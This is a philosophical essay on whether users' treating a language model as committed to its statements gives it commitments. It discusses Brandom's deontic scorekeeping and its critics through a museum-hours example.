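# Whether treating an AI system as committed makes it committed: attitude-dependent normative status and language models

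## What is a commitment, and what is being asked about AI systems?

Normative pragmatism, a view in the philosophy of language, holds that rules and obligations exist first in how people treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect, and that people put them into words only later. The philosopher Robert Brandom developed the view most fully in *Making It Explicit* (1994). His main case is ordinary conversation, in which a person who makes a claim takes on a commitment and her listeners hold her responsible for it. Many people who talk with language models now ask them for reasons, object when they contradict themselves and wait for a correction. Philosophers have begun to argue over whether this treatment gives the models commitments of their own.

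Suppose Ana and Ben are planning a trip to a city and ask a model about opening hours. The reply includes the sentence "The museum is open on Mondays." Ana holds the model to this. She asks why, and when a later reply lists every museum in the city as closed on Mondays, she points out the contradiction and expects a correction. Ben treats the sentence as a reading from an instrument. If such readings are usually right, he will plan around them, and if they are inconsistent, he will look for a better source, but it does not occur to him that the instrument owes him an explanation.

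Ana and Ben could agree about the museum's real hours, how the software works and how often it errs. They would still disagree about whether the model is the sort of thing that can be answerable for what it says.

### Status and attitude

Brandom calls being committed to a claim, or having the right to make one, a *deontic status*. "Deontic" comes from the Greek for what is binding, and a deontic status is a normative standing, like owing money or holding a driving licence. A *deontic attitude* is the practical act of taking someone, oneself included, to have such a standing. A bank that sends you a demand for payment displays this attitude, but you may not have the status of owing the money, since banks sometimes write to the wrong person.

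A *commitment* is what a claim or promise binds its maker to, even if she does not realize everything it involves. An *entitlement* is the right to a commitment, which others can challenge. A museum guide who guesses the opening hours and states them as fact is committed to the claim but not entitled to it. A visitor who has the printed timetable but says nothing is entitled to a claim she has not made.

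To *attribute* a commitment is to take someone else to have it, as Ana does with the model. To *acknowledge* a commitment is to take oneself to have it. To *undertake* a commitment is to do something that makes it proper for others to attribute it, usually by asserting the claim or something that implies it. Undertaking is not a mental act, so the guide can undertake a commitment about Mondays while thinking about something else. Because the definition concerns when attribution is proper, it allows for attributions that are improper.

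Commitment differs from belief, although Brandom calls the belief-like kind "doxastic commitment." A belief, in the everyday sense, is a state of a person that guides what she expects and does. A person's commitments include the consequences of what she says, most of which she has never thought about. A guide who announces that the museum is open on Mondays is committed to its being open on Easter Monday, and to the falsity of any leaflet with different hours, even if he has never thought about Easter or the leaflet. A visitor who finds the doors locked on Easter Monday has a fair complaint against him. The guide can reply that he meant ordinary Mondays, but then he is amending his claim.

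Engineers who build AI agents use the word more narrowly. *Empty Commitments* (2026) covers only promises of future action, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow." It compares them with the agent's tools and its ability to act after its turn ends, schedule later actions, keep memory across sessions or create obligations for third parties. A promise without that backing is an empty commitment. Statements about the agent's abilities, suggestions to the user and polite closings do not count as commitments, and the museum sentence would not count either, since it promises nothing. This sense is still related to commitment to a claim. Brandom, in *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, argues that nobody can intend to put a ball through a hoop without knowing what would have to be true for the attempt to succeed. On his account, committing oneself to act depends on being able to make and defend claims,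 so commitment to a claim is more basic than commitment to act.

Brandom took from Immanuel Kant the idea that judging is a way of making oneself responsible. As Graves explains Brandom's reading, someone who makes a judgement takes on a duty to integrate it with her other commitments and to reject whatever is incompatible with it. From Ludwig Wittgenstein, Brandom took the difference between following a rule and merely matching a pattern. According to Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, a machine can print sums that agree with arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and demand a justification. Brandom also drew on Wilfrid Sellars, an American philosopher of the previous generation, who described knowledge as a position in a "space of reasons", meaning that to credit someone with knowledge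 is to credit her with being able to justify it. The resulting view is pragmatist because it explains meaning by use, and normative because it is concerned with correct use. In *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, Brandom contrasts theorists who ask how it is correct to use words with behaviourists such as W. V. Quine, who avoid talk of correctness and describe what speakers are disposed to do.

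### Keeping score

Brandom compares conversation to a game in which every player keeps score on every other. MacFarlane (2009), a critic of the theory, explains in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism* that in the simplest case a player's score is a list of the claims she is committed to, with a star beside those she is entitled to. It helps to record commitments and entitlements separately, because a person can be entitled to a claim she has not made. Let C_s(x) be the set of claims to which scorekeeper s takes participant x to be committed, and E_s(x) the set to which s takes x to be entitled.

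The scorekeeper also has views about how claims bear on one another. She takes some claims to commit a speaker to others, some to support others without guaranteeing them, and some to be incompatible, which for Brandom means that commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. In MacFarlane's example, Jill is keeping score on Tom, who says that boysenberries are red. Jill writes down "red" and also "colored," which Tom never mentioned, because she takes the first claim to commit him to the second. If she already has him down for "blue," she gives neither color a star, her mark for entitlement. If she thinks that a boysenberry's being red is good evidence that it is edible, she stars "edible" whenever she has starred "red," unless Tom is committed to something that conflicts with "edible."

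Generalized, the rules for changing the score are these.

- When x asserts p, s adds p to C_s(x), together with everything to which, in s's view, p commits x. She also adds p to E_s(x) by default, along with the claims that p supports.
- When C_s(x) contains both p and q, and s takes them to be incompatible, she strikes both from E_s(x). Both stay in C_s(x).
- When someone appropriately challenges p, s removes p from E_s(x). She restores it if x produces a supporting claim to which x is entitled, or defers successfully to another participant.
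- When x retracts p, s removes p from C_s(x), and with it any consequences that x owed to p alone. A claim that p had been blocking may then return to E_s(x).

Under Brandom's rules, speakers are treated as entitled to their claims until someone raises a doubt. If they had to prove each claim first, they would also have to prove every claim used in the proof, and no conversation could start.

A player is open to sanction, meaning a response that punishes or rewards, when she has a commitment without the matching entitlement, however she came to be in that position. Suppose Tom claims that an apple is ripe and is challenged. He can win back his entitlement by saying that it is a Winesap and it is red. Jill will accept this if *she* thinks that red Winesaps are ripe, even if Tom has never connected the two facts. The score therefore does not show whether a speaker inferred one claim from another,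 and MacFarlane concludes that inference has no official place in inferentialism. Ana can likewise keep score on a language model without knowing whether the reason in its second reply helped produce the first. But because the score leaves out where claims come from, it is thin evidence that anything in the model corresponds to having a reason.

In the museum case, let m be "The museum is open on Mondays," r be "The museum's website lists Monday hours," and c be "All the city's museums close on Mondays." Ana assumes the museum is one of the city's. The table leaves out unspoken consequences.

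| What happens | C_Ana(model) | E_Ana(model) | Ben's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply contains m | m | m | one reading |
| Ana asks why | m | none | no change |
| The next reply contains r | m, r | m, r | a second reading, in line with the first |
| A later reply contains c | m, r, c | r | readings conflict; he trusts them less |
| Ana objects, and the next reply withdraws m | r, c | r, c | another reading, of doubtful value |

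In the fourth row, m and c cancel each other's entitlement while both commitments stand, which is what Ana complains about. In the last row, c regains its entitlement because nothing blocks it now. The website's Monday hours, which may be last summer's, would ordinarily support m, but c blocks it, so m does not return.

Ben keeps no page for the model, not even the blank one he would keep for a stranger who had not yet spoken but could. He does keep one for himself. If he tells Ana "Let's go on Monday, it's open," he undertakes a commitment to m, and both of them put it on his score. When Ana asks how he knows, he can say that the model is usually right about such things, much as he might cite a barometer. But on his own view of the model, he cannot pass the question on to it as he would to the guide, who would then have to answer it.

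In conversation as Brandom describes it, only the participants keep score. There is no equivalent of a baseball umpire to settle the official result, which is one reason it is hard to say whether Ana or Ben has the score right.

MacFarlane also questions the score's basic entries, commitment and entitlement, which Brandom introduces as counterparts of obligation and permission. MacFarlane says he knows what it is to be obliged to pay his taxes, but asks what it would be to be obliged *to the claim that frogs are amphibians*. It cannot be an obligation to assert the claim and all its consequences, because there are infinitely many of them and a sensible speaker leaves the obvious ones unsaid. It might be an obligation to show, on request, that one is entitled to the commitment, but that explains commitment in terms of itself. He compares a commitment to a strike in baseball, which is not itself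 a duty. One understands a strike by learning which events count as strikes, how they change the count, and what the batter must do after three. He argues that scorekeepers who dropped the words "commitment" and "entitlement" and simply wrote sentences in red and yellow columns would be playing the same game. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, likewise denies that the analogy with obligation and permission can be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all.

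The objection applies to Ana's case. If a commitment is only an entry in a score, she can easily give the model one, but it is not obvious that this amounts to much. If it is an obligation, someone has to say what the model is obliged to do. MacFarlane's version does keep a link with obligation, because the other players may sanction anyone who has an entry in the red column without a match in the yellow one. A defender of Ana's scorecard would have to explain what it would mean to sanction a piece of software.

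The two sets are also coarse. Much of what language models produce is hedged, as in "The museum is probably open on Mondays, but check before you go." *Brandom's deontic scorekeeping model and the assertive family* argues that Brandom's model, which is built around outright assertion, lacks the resources to handle assertive speech acts with weaker degrees of commitment. A hedge can go into C_s(x) as a full commitment to the weaker claim that the museum is probably open, but the paper disputes that this captures everything a speaker does by hedging.

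### The question about models

To build a chat model, developers first train a program on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then adjust it using people's judgements of its answers. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses an argument by the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn, who point out that this second stage shapes a model's dispositions through human assessments of its credibility. So people's attitudes affect how the model behaves, but that alone does not give it a normative status.

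Ana has m in C_Ana(model), which is an undisputed fact about Ana. Philosophers dispute whether the model itself is committed to m, and whether attitudes like hers make it so. Anyone who answers yes needs an account of how attitudes can create statuses, and has to say whether any attribution is enough or only a proper one. Anyone who answers no has to name something that the guide has and the model lacks. Appealing to Brandom does not settle the question. Fenoglio uses Brandom to argue that in conversations with language models, the human carries out all the normative activity. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also works from Brandom but concludes that an AI system has a place in the space of reasons, provided it can offer reasons and ask others for theirs.

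Treating a model as committed also differs from ascribing beliefs to it in order to predict its outputs. Ben could predict them very well this way without treating the model as committed to anything.

Whether the model is conscious is a separate question too. Brandom distinguishes sentience, the capacity to be awake and to feel, from sapience, which he explains in terms of reasons and responsibility, and the game of giving and asking for reasons requires sapience. A newborn baby feels a good deal but has made no commitments, while people hold banks to their promises even though banks feel nothing. A sceptic will answer that a bank borrows its standing from the people who run it. Some philosophers make consciousness a condition of moral agency, and they would include it as a premise in the argument about commitment. Fenoglio, by contrast, separates standing from capability altogether, arguing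 that no performance by a model, however good, could show that it occupies a position in a normative practice, because that position is not an ability.

The question also doesn't depend on whether the model's words mean anything. If the guide mutters "The museum is open on Mondays" in his sleep, the sentence has its usual English meaning, but nobody is committed to it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) treats whether a machine-learning system commits to a content as a further question, beyond whether its outputs have content. It sorts theories of assertion into four families, which define assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments that go with it. Brandom's theory belongs to the last family. It separates content from commitment less cleanly than other theories do, because it explains a sentence's content by its role in keeping score. But the scorekeepers who give the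 sentence its content can be people like Ana and the guide, which leaves open whether the model itself is committed to anything.

Legal liability concerns who pays or puts things right when Ana and Ben find the museum shut. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) argues that organisations which deploy language-generating systems must take responsibility for the systems' "commitments" (the scare quotes are the paper's), because a system cannot suffer the consequences of breaking them. A person can be responsible for something that has no commitments of its own, as the owner of a faulty boiler is. Someone can also be committed without being legally liable, since a ten-year-old can be bound by a promise that no court would enforce.

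## How could people's attitudes create a commitment?

Some statuses exist only because people act as if they did. A printed slip of paper is money because shopkeepers accept it, and they accept it because they expect other people to. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom extends this idea to all norms, even those that give words their meanings. He claims that they come from people treating acts as correct or incorrect. If he is right, commitments come from such treatment too, and how Ana treats a language model is at least the right sort of thing to produce one. He begins by arguing that norms can't all be explicit rules and can't be mere regularities of behaviour.

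### Rules and regularities

Brandom, using an argument from Wittgenstein, concludes that some norms are implicit in practice. Not every norm can be an explicit rule, because people can misread rules. Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, imagines someone who reads the rule that "green" applies to green things as covering green things until tomorrow and blue things after that. Correcting him would take a further rule about how to read the first, and he could misread that too. At some point people must apply words correctly without consulting a rule.

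Brandom argues that a norm can't just be a regularity in what people do, because any finite stretch of behaviour fits endlessly many patterns. A guide who has told visitors every week since May that the museum is open on Mondays has followed the pattern "say it is open", but also the pattern "say it is open until October, then say it is closed." Whichever he says in October, he will have followed one of them. Brandom calls this the gerrymandering problem. He doesn't think appealing to the guide's dispositions helps, because if whatever the guide is disposed to say counts as right, the guide can never be wrong. By the same reasoning, no one could read a language model's commitments off the patterns in its output, since those patterns don't settle which replies would be errors.

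### The leaf and the hut

Brandom looks instead at how people respond to one another's acts. In his example, members of an imagined early community may enter a certain hut only if they show a leaf from the right kind of tree. Nobody has stated this rule, and the members may lack the words to state it. The rule shows in their response when someone walks in without a leaf, because they beat him with sticks. An observer who recorded only who went in and out would miss the norm, because people might break it often.

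The beating is a sanction, and Brandom initially explains deontic attitudes through sanctions. Treating someone as committed to showing a leaf means being willing to punish him if he doesn't show one. Treating him as entitled to enter means letting him in unharmed.

One can describe a beating without normative words: it hurts, and people tend to do less of what gets them hurt. But beatings are behaviour too, and a finite series of them fits as many patterns as a finite series of entries does. The villagers can also beat the wrong man because they overlooked his leaf, so a list of the people they beat doesn't settle who deserves a beating, which is what the norm concerns.

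Instead of being beaten, the offender might be forbidden to attend the weekly festival. Nothing need physically stop him from walking in, so describing his loss requires saying what he was allowed to do before and is not allowed to do now. If he goes anyway, the others might beat him, or they might take away another permission, such as speaking at the next assembly. Brandom sees no reason why this chain of penalties must end in a beating. The penalty for breaking one norm can be a change in what other norms allow, and a theorist describing the arrangement may never reach a level where she can drop words like "allowed". This is what Brandom means when he says that it is norms "all the way down".

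The argument about misreading rules does not apply here, because it depended on the idea that a person had to understand one rule before he could apply another. The villagers can turn the man away without understanding anything first. But the theorist's explanation of what they are doing has no natural stopping point if she insists on defining each permission by another.

The festival example also suggests an answer to a question MacFarlane's criticism raised, namely what it would mean to sanction a piece of software. Ana can't beat a model, but she can sanction it in ways that don't have to hurt it. She can mark a reply as bad, and if the developers train on such ratings, this works a little like a beating because it makes similar replies less likely. She can also do something closer to the festival ban. When the model's replies contradict each other, she stops counting it as entitled to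 the Monday claim, objects if a later reply relies on the claim, and doesn't repeat it to Ben on the model's authority.

A sceptic will say that the ban penalises only a villager who was permitted to attend in the first place. If the model never had any entitlements, Ana has only changed her notes. The sceptic has a point, because a sanction that consists in altering a status can't also prove that its target has one.

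### Taking the queen's shilling

In his third chapter Brandom asks how attributing a commitment is related to undertaking one. One natural answer is that undertaking comes first: a person binds herself, and other people then take note of it. Brandom finds this kind of picture in Kant. Kiesselbach (2012) explains in *Constructing Commitment* that, on this picture, the law behind a judgement binds only a person who has imposed it on herself.

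Brandom starts with attributing commitments and defines both undertaking and acknowledging them in terms of it. He has two reasons. First, if binding oneself were a private mental act, it would need content, because one binds oneself *to* something. But Brandom wants to explain content in terms of commitments, so he can't assume it at the start. Second, if a person were bound by whatever she took herself to be bound by, she could never be wrong about her own commitments. On his account, she can be committed to more than she realizes, because other people also attribute commitments to her.

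His illustration is an old British recruiting practice in which a man enlisted by accepting a shilling, "the queen's shilling", from the recruiting officer. He might have been drunk, or have thought the officer was buying him a beer. The army would then treat him as a soldier, and as a deserter if he failed to appear. What he thought he was doing made no difference, because taking the coin licensed others to hold him to military service.

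This example is the most useful one for anyone who thinks that users could bind a model. The recruit joined the army without knowing it, because he performed a public act and a practice gave that act its significance. His case can be used against people who deny that a model undertakes anything on the grounds that it doesn't know what it is doing or doesn't intend to commit itself. A model's reply is also public, and in ordinary conversation anyone who says "The museum is open on Mondays" licenses listeners to hold her to it. Ana can therefore argue that the model has committed itself as the recruit did. The hut example helps her much less, since a farmer can beat a donkey into changing its route without the donkey owing anybody anything.

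The recruit's case shows that someone can be committed without understanding that particular commitment, but not that something could be committed without understanding any. The recruit already had debts and promises, could have refused the coin, and could understand orders. He could also complain if the army didn't pay him, and some philosophers think that commitment depends on this kind of two-way relation. The officer exploited a moment's inattention to add one more commitment to those the man already had. Armies also bought horses, fed them, put them to work and punished them for bolting, but the horses never enlisted.

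The army also had a settled practice, in which officers and courts agreed on what accepting the coin did. Ana and Ben disagree about what a model's reply does, as do other users, so Ana may be more like a passer-by who hands a man a shilling and tells him he is now a soldier.

### Is the explanation circular?

Brandom calls his view phenomenalism about norms. *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism* (Lauer, 2009) describes phenomenalism about any kind of thing as the view that what belongs to that kind depends entirely on what people take to belong to it. On this view of commitments, two communities could not differ in who is committed to what unless they also differed in their attitudes.

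Critics ask how Brandom should describe the attitudes. If he describes them without normative words, in terms of sticks and pain, his description fits many different norms. If he says that the villagers treat an entry *as incorrect*, or that they attribute a commitment *properly*, he has used the notion he set out to explain. Gideon Rosen, whom Kiesselbach quotes, compares this to saying that a painting is an authentic Vermeer just in case it is correctly attributed to Vermeer, which is true but doesn't explain what makes a painting a Vermeer. The abstract of *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls the opening chapter of *Making It Explicit* one of the most unsatisfactory parts of the book.

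Hattiangadi illustrates the problem with two members of Brandom's early community, John and Emma. John points at something and says "That's red." Emma now attributes commitments to him, which at this stage can only mean that she becomes disposed to punish him in some circumstances and not in others. When she later punishes him, she may have taken him to be committed to the thing's not being blue, or to its not being grue, where "grue" is an artificial word for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Her punishing behaviour so far fits both. She can't settle it by thinking "he committed himself to its not being blue", because Brandom is explaining how thoughts with contents arise in the first place, and Emma doesn't have any yet.

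Suppose Emma can attribute specific commitments after all. Then she can do so correctly or incorrectly, and something has to determine which attributions are correct. Her actual pattern of behavior can't, for the reason just given. If a rule she has in mind determines it, we can ask whether she has understood the rule correctly, and the regress starts again.

Hattiangadi considers three ways out. The first is that Emma simply perceives who is committed to what. But then the commitments exist before anyone's attitudes, and Brandom thinks that people create them. The second is that we supply the standards in describing the community. Brandom does write that the villagers' attitudes create statuses *according to* an interpretation of them. This would make sense for an anthropologist visiting strangers, who has to start from her own standards. It makes less sense in an account of how norms could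 exist before anybody could state one, because the villagers' unstated norms would then depend on our stated ones. The third is that Brandom takes norms as given and never meant to explain them. Hattiangadi finds this reading attractive for most of the book, but Brandom says he intends to meet the requirements Wittgenstein set, and if he declines to explain norms, he owes a reason for thinking they need no explanation.

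She concludes that the theory is at best a "sophisticated dispositionalism", which isn't good enough by Brandom's own standards. But she thinks he was too quick to dismiss dispositions, and that if someone could show how they fix what a speaker means, the rest of his theory could rest on that. In the AI case, the model's own dispositions might then matter more than Ana's attitude to them.

Her criticism of the hut story succeeds, and Brandom's defenders hardly dispute it. Kiesselbach says that the stories about sanctions, taken by themselves, have convinced few serious readers. His defence depends on a second idea, that people attribute normative statuses only from inside a normative practice. In Brandom's words, "We are always already inside the game of giving and asking for reasons."

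Kiesselbach accepts that the theorist must use normative words, and argues that the resulting circle is harmless. He assumes that people's dispositions to approve and object influence one another and converge over time, and that anyone who calls an objection right or wrong, including a philosopher, displays a disposition of her own and so joins the process. For example, a visitor complains that a guide misled him about the opening hours. The guide replies that "open" never meant the hour when the cleaners are in, but a second visitor sides with the first. Next time the guide speaks more carefully, and the visitors ask more exact questions. If a philosopher who has watched all this says that the first complaint was fair, she influences the process too. On this view, words like "rule" and "correct" help people calibrate their reactions against one another's. The circle lies in the practice,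 where each person's attitude responds to everyone else's, and the theorist's explanation only describes it.

He also points out that Brandom saves part of his answer for the eighth chapter, on pronouns. If Ana says "The museum is open on Mondays" and the guide answers "It closed for good in March", the guide's "it" refers to the museum Ana meant, although they believe different things about it. People who can talk like this can separate what Ana takes to be true of the museum from what is true of it. That distinction isn't available to people whose practice consists only of approving and disapproving.

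This answers Rosen's complaint fairly well, because we can now describe what normative words do. It does little to satisfy someone who wanted to see norms arise from something non-normative. An outsider with no practice of her own would see only dispositions that have converged so far, and those fit many possible continuations. Kiesselbach has to reply that no such outsider exists.

If he is right, when Ana says that the model is committed, she is pushing the practice one way rather than reporting a fact from outside it, and Ben is pushing it the other way. People can still converge on a mistake. Kiesselbach adds that Brandom sets no limit on how complex the relevant dispositions may be or on what may carry them out, and that one can think of them as algorithms. So the definition of an attitude does not by itself exclude machines from the process.

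Lauer defends Brandom too, but thinks Brandom is partly mistaken about what his own book does. In it, Brandom tries to say what people must do to count as meaning and believing things, without using words like "means" or "believes". Lauer compares this to saying what counts as a proper serve in tennis, as opposed to playing tennis. The book therefore avoids the charge of reducing talk about meaning to talk about norms. But it still relies on norms, and Lauer sets a demanding standard for what counts as one. People subject to genuine norms must grasp and follow them, and it must be possible for everyone to be wrong at once about what the norms require. In folk dancing, a step is right if all the dancers agree that it is, but a claim can be false even if everyone agrees that it's true. Lauer goes through Brandom's account stage by stage and finds that it doesn't meet the standard at the points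 where Brandom says it does.

He therefore reads the last chapter as dissolving the problem. A participant in a conversation interprets the others and holds them to what they say, while an observer describes what they do. We need both perspectives, and neither reduces to the other, so we should not expect even a complete observer's description to yield a participant's verdict about who is committed to what. Hattiangadi said that Brandom, read as taking norms for granted, lacked this sort of argument. Accepting it means giving up a good deal, including the hope of explaining how attitudes produce norms where there were none.

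Ana and Ben fit Lauer's two perspectives, but he wouldn't call the choice between them a matter of taste. We can describe almost anything as having beliefs, even a thermostat, but Lauer reserves full-blown thought for beings whose practices we can make sense of only in that way. He also says that the signs on a computer screen may be correct or incorrect to a reader without being so to the computer. He was writing in 2009 about books and information displays, and extending the point to a system that answers objections would take a separate argument. Still, Lauer's standard is much higher than the one a recruit meets by taking a shilling by accident.

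### What Ana can borrow from the debate

The difficulty about Emma arises because she has no concepts, whereas nobody in this debate doubts that Ana means Mondays when she complains that two replies about Mondays conflict. Hattiangadi concedes in a footnote about Rosen that it makes sense for people's attitudes to create something like money, because people already have the thoughts this requires. Brandom's problem is that he wants attitudes to create the contents of thoughts as well. Someone could accept all of Hattiangadi's criticism and still hold that users' attitudes give models a new kind of standing, in the way that shoppers' attitudes give paper its value. The circularity objection, which is the most serious one against Brandom's theory of norms, is therefore a poor objection to Ana.

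It does leave her dependent on a human practice that already has norms, including norms about what can go on a scorecard. Money is also an easy case, because a banknote doesn't have to do anything to be worth ten pounds, whereas a commitment requires something of whoever has it.

Laurier shows how hard it is to say what a commitment requires by explaining why the analogy between commitment and entitlement and obligation and permission fails. If you are obliged to do something, you are permitted to do it, but you can be committed to something without being entitled to it, like the guide who states a guess as fact. If commitment always brought obligation, and permission always brought entitlement, then the guide would be obliged, therefore permitted, and therefore entitled to his guess. He isn't entitled to it, so at least one of those two assumptions is false.

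Brandom also suggests that being committed to doing something could mean not being entitled to refrain from it. By this definition, a man who has promised one friend to go to the museum on Monday and another to stay away is entitled to do neither, because each promise removes his entitlement to break it. But as Laurier points out, Brandom allows that a person with incompatible commitments may be entitled to carry out one of them.

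His most striking case is a man who is committed to killing his neighbour because he has said he will. It seems wrong to conclude that he has any reason to do it. A defender of Brandom could reply that the commitment gives him no reason to kill anyone and only makes certain responses appropriate, such as "Do you take that back?" This is close to MacFarlane's comparison with a strike in baseball. It may be enough for Ana, who wants to ask the model that kind of question, but it is much less than the real army duties the recruit acquired when he took the shilling.

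Laurier's own proposed repair is to connect entitlements with *acknowledgements* of commitments, because reasons seem to bear on whether someone should acknowledge a commitment, and Brandom's relations between statuses leave this out. This repair helps Ana less, because she can attribute commitments to the model but can't acknowledge one on its behalf.

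## Does being treated as committed make something committed?

Someone who wants to defend Ana's scorecard could offer a very short argument.

1. People's attitudes create commitments.
2. Ana and many other users take a language model to be committed to what it says.
3. So the model is committed to what it says.

Brandom would accept the first step. The second is a claim about users, and we can't know how many share Ana's attitude without studying them, because a person who types "But you just said the opposite!" may mean it no more seriously than a driver shouting at a car that won't start. But Ana does mean it, and one sincere user is enough to test the argument.

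The conclusion doesn't follow. "Attitudes create commitments" could mean that every commitment comes from somebody's attitudes, or it could mean that whenever somebody takes a thing to be committed, it is. All wine comes from grapes, but plenty of grapes end up as raisins. Let A_s(x, p) stand for "s takes x to be committed to p" and C(x, p) for "x is committed to p." Brandom's claim that commitments can't differ unless attitudes do leaves room for attitudes that create no commitment at all. The argument needs a much stronger principle:

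If A_s(x, p) for at least one person s, then C(x, p).

Brandom can't accept that treating something as committed makes it committed, because then every attribution of a commitment would be correct. If a bank demanded repayment from the wrong person, the demand itself would put him in debt.

### Room for mistakes

Brandom insists on the difference between having a status and being taken to have it, which he calls "essential to the notion of genuinely normative status" (quoted in Fossen, *Politicizing Brandom's Pragmatism*). Suppose a guide says that the museum is closed on Mondays, but Ana mishears "closed" as "open" in a noisy hall. She attributes the wrong claim to him, finds the doors locked on Monday and goes back to complain. Her complaint would be fair if taking him to be committed made him so, but in fact she owes him an apology.

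People also miss commitments that others have, as the guide and his listeners may all miss the one about Easter Monday. Maroldi (*Making Normativity Explicit*, 2015) points out that a person who acknowledges one claim may fail to acknowledge another that follows from it, although she ought to. So nobody's actual records, including the guide's own, determine what he is committed to.

Brandom also rejects letting the community decide instead of Ana, although she could then be wrong by disagreeing with everyone else. Marchettoni (2014), in *Brandom's Theory of the Institution of Norms*, summarizes Brandom's reasons. Theorists who appeal to the community's verdict tend to treat the community as if it were a person, but its members assess one another's remarks, and they rarely all agree. A theorist who says that the experts speak for everyone has to explain what makes someone an expert. Experts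 have a certain authority, which is already a normative status, so the theorist has assumed part of what she set out to explain. Fossen adds that if the community decided, a whole community could never be wrong.

Brandom instead starts from relations between individuals, each keeping score on the others. He calls this an "I–thou" account of social life, as opposed to an "I–we" account. *Brandom's Challenges* observes that he uses the label mainly to mark what he rejects.

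He does allow some exceptions. He thinks a community can't be mistaken about its own greeting gestures, such as those of the Kwakiutl, a Native American people. Nor can it be mistaken, he thinks, about which of its members are married. If the standing of language models were another exception, users could make models committed just by all agreeing that they are.

Fossen thinks that Brandom is wrong about the exceptions. The argument over gay marriage was about whom a community ought to count as married, and neither side thought existing custom settled the question. Whether people greet each other with the right hand or the left is arbitrary only if none of their other commitments bear on the choice, and people can always argue about whether any do. They may find that a supposedly harmless convention hides a bias or strengthens somebody's power over others. A user could raise a similar objection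 to a convention of treating chatbots as committed. If a customer complains to the software and it returns an apology, the company that runs it may never hear about the problem. She then has a reason to care which convention people adopt, so the choice is not arbitrary.

### Proper attribution

Brandom's own solution is to count only attributions that are proper. As Maroldi reads the book, phenomenalism about norms is only Brandom's starting point. Later he explains norms through what people *properly* take to be correct, and uses the name "normative phenomenalism." With this change, the principle connecting attitudes to commitments becomes:

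C(x, p) if and only if it is proper to take x to be committed to p.

The short argument now also needs the premise that Ana's attitude toward the model is proper, and her having the attitude doesn't show that it is. Brandom is also explaining one normative notion by another, which is the circle that Hattiangadi and Kiesselbach argued about. But even someone who finds the circle harmless still has to work out whether Ana's attribution is proper.

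Ana might put the wrong claim on the model's page, for instance by reading "usually open" as "open." Ben thinks she made a different mistake by giving the model a page at all. Maroldi describes a last stage in Brandom's account that concerns this second kind of mistake, and covers when it is correct to interpret creatures as keeping score. Brandom treats such an interpretation as itself a piece of scorekeeping, so it too can be proper or improper.

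In Fossen's example, a bricklayer takes various things to be true of a pile of bricks, such as that they are brown and suitable for a wall, without taking the bricks to be committed to anything. But we can imagine a ritual in which people attribute beliefs and intentions to bricks. On Fossen's reading, Brandom has no definition that rules the bricks out as participants. Whether they take part in the ritual depends on whether treating them as participants is appropriate on some interpretation of the ritual.

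This helps Ana a little, since Ben can't refute her just by saying that software is the wrong kind of thing. But the people in the ritual are as sincere as she is, and hardly anyone would conclude that their bricks had commitments. Ana shares their attitude, so she has to find something else that makes her attribution proper and theirs improper.

### Who decides what is proper?

When Ana calls her attribution proper, she speaks as one scorekeeper among others, and so does Ben when he denies it. Brandom thinks nobody can judge from any other position. Each scorekeeper draws her own line between what is so and what others take to be so.

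Let K_s(x) be the set of claims that s thinks x takes himself to be committed to. As before, C_s(x) is the set of claims that s takes x to be committed to. Suppose a guide says that the museum is open every Monday, and Ana knows, but he doesn't, that the king's birthday falls on a Monday this year. K_Ana(guide) contains only what he would agree that he said. C_Ana(guide) also contains "The museum is open on the king's birthday." Ana can therefore distinguish the guide's status from his attitude within her own records, by comparing the two sets.

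Another visitor might think that everyone understands "every Monday" to leave out public holidays. He would still distinguish what is correct from what is taken to be correct, but he would draw the line in a different place. According to Brandom, scorekeepers share "the structure, not the content" of this distinction. They all draw it, but they disagree about which claims fall on which side.

Ordinary language lets a speaker report someone's belief in the believer's terms or in the speaker's own. Ben can say, "Ana thinks the model owes her an explanation," which reports her view in words she would accept. He can also say, "Ana thinks of a text generator that it owes her an explanation," which describes the object of her belief in his terms. Philosophers call the first kind of report *de dicto* and the second *de re*. Ana can likewise say that Ben treats a speaker who owes him an answer as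 though it were a barometer. Each can describe the other's attitude accurately without conceding anything, so they can disagree about the same thing instead of talking past each other.

The notation has C_Ana and C_Ben but no C without a subscript, which the conclusion of the short argument seems to need. Brandom denies that anyone occupies a "bird's-eye view above the fray" from which to supply it, and he writes that "there is never any final answer to what is correct." But he also says that the different points of view "are not all of equal worth." People have to work out case by case who has the better reasons, which he calls "a messy retail business."

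Ana therefore can't rest her case on her score. When she tells Ben, "It committed itself to Monday," she commits herself to a claim, which nobody doubts she can do, so Ben can ask what entitles her to it. "I take it to be committed" doesn't answer him, just as "I think so" wouldn't if he asked how she knew the museum's hours. The short argument consists of little more than "I take it to be committed," so it gives someone who already disagrees with Ana no reason to accept her claim.

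### Is there a fact about the model?

Brandom wants statuses to come from attitudes, but he also wants it to be possible for everyone to be wrong about them. *Between Phenomenalism and Objectivism* (Laurier 2005) reconstructs and critically examines Brandom's attempt to secure both. Laurier takes Brandom to claim that social practices can produce objective statuses and can give objective content to what people say. The two claims are separate, because Brandom could be right about content and wrong about statuses.

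The content of "The museum is open on Mondays" is the easier case. Reinikainen's *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity* describes the general problem for pragmatists who won't explain truth as a match between sentences and the world. They have to show in some other way how the world constrains what people say. In the museum's case, even if every visitor believed it was open on Mondays, they would find the doors locked if it was closed.

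It is harder to say what, like the locked door, would settle whether the model is committed to the museum's being open on Mondays. Ana and Ben could watch everything the software does and still disagree. A defender of Brandom can reply that most claims about what people owe one another are like this. No observation shows by itself that the guide owes a visitor an apology, yet we don't conclude that it's a matter of taste. I think this reply is fair but incomplete. People who argue about the guide already agree that guides can owe apologies, while Ana and Ben don't share the assumption that models can have commitments.

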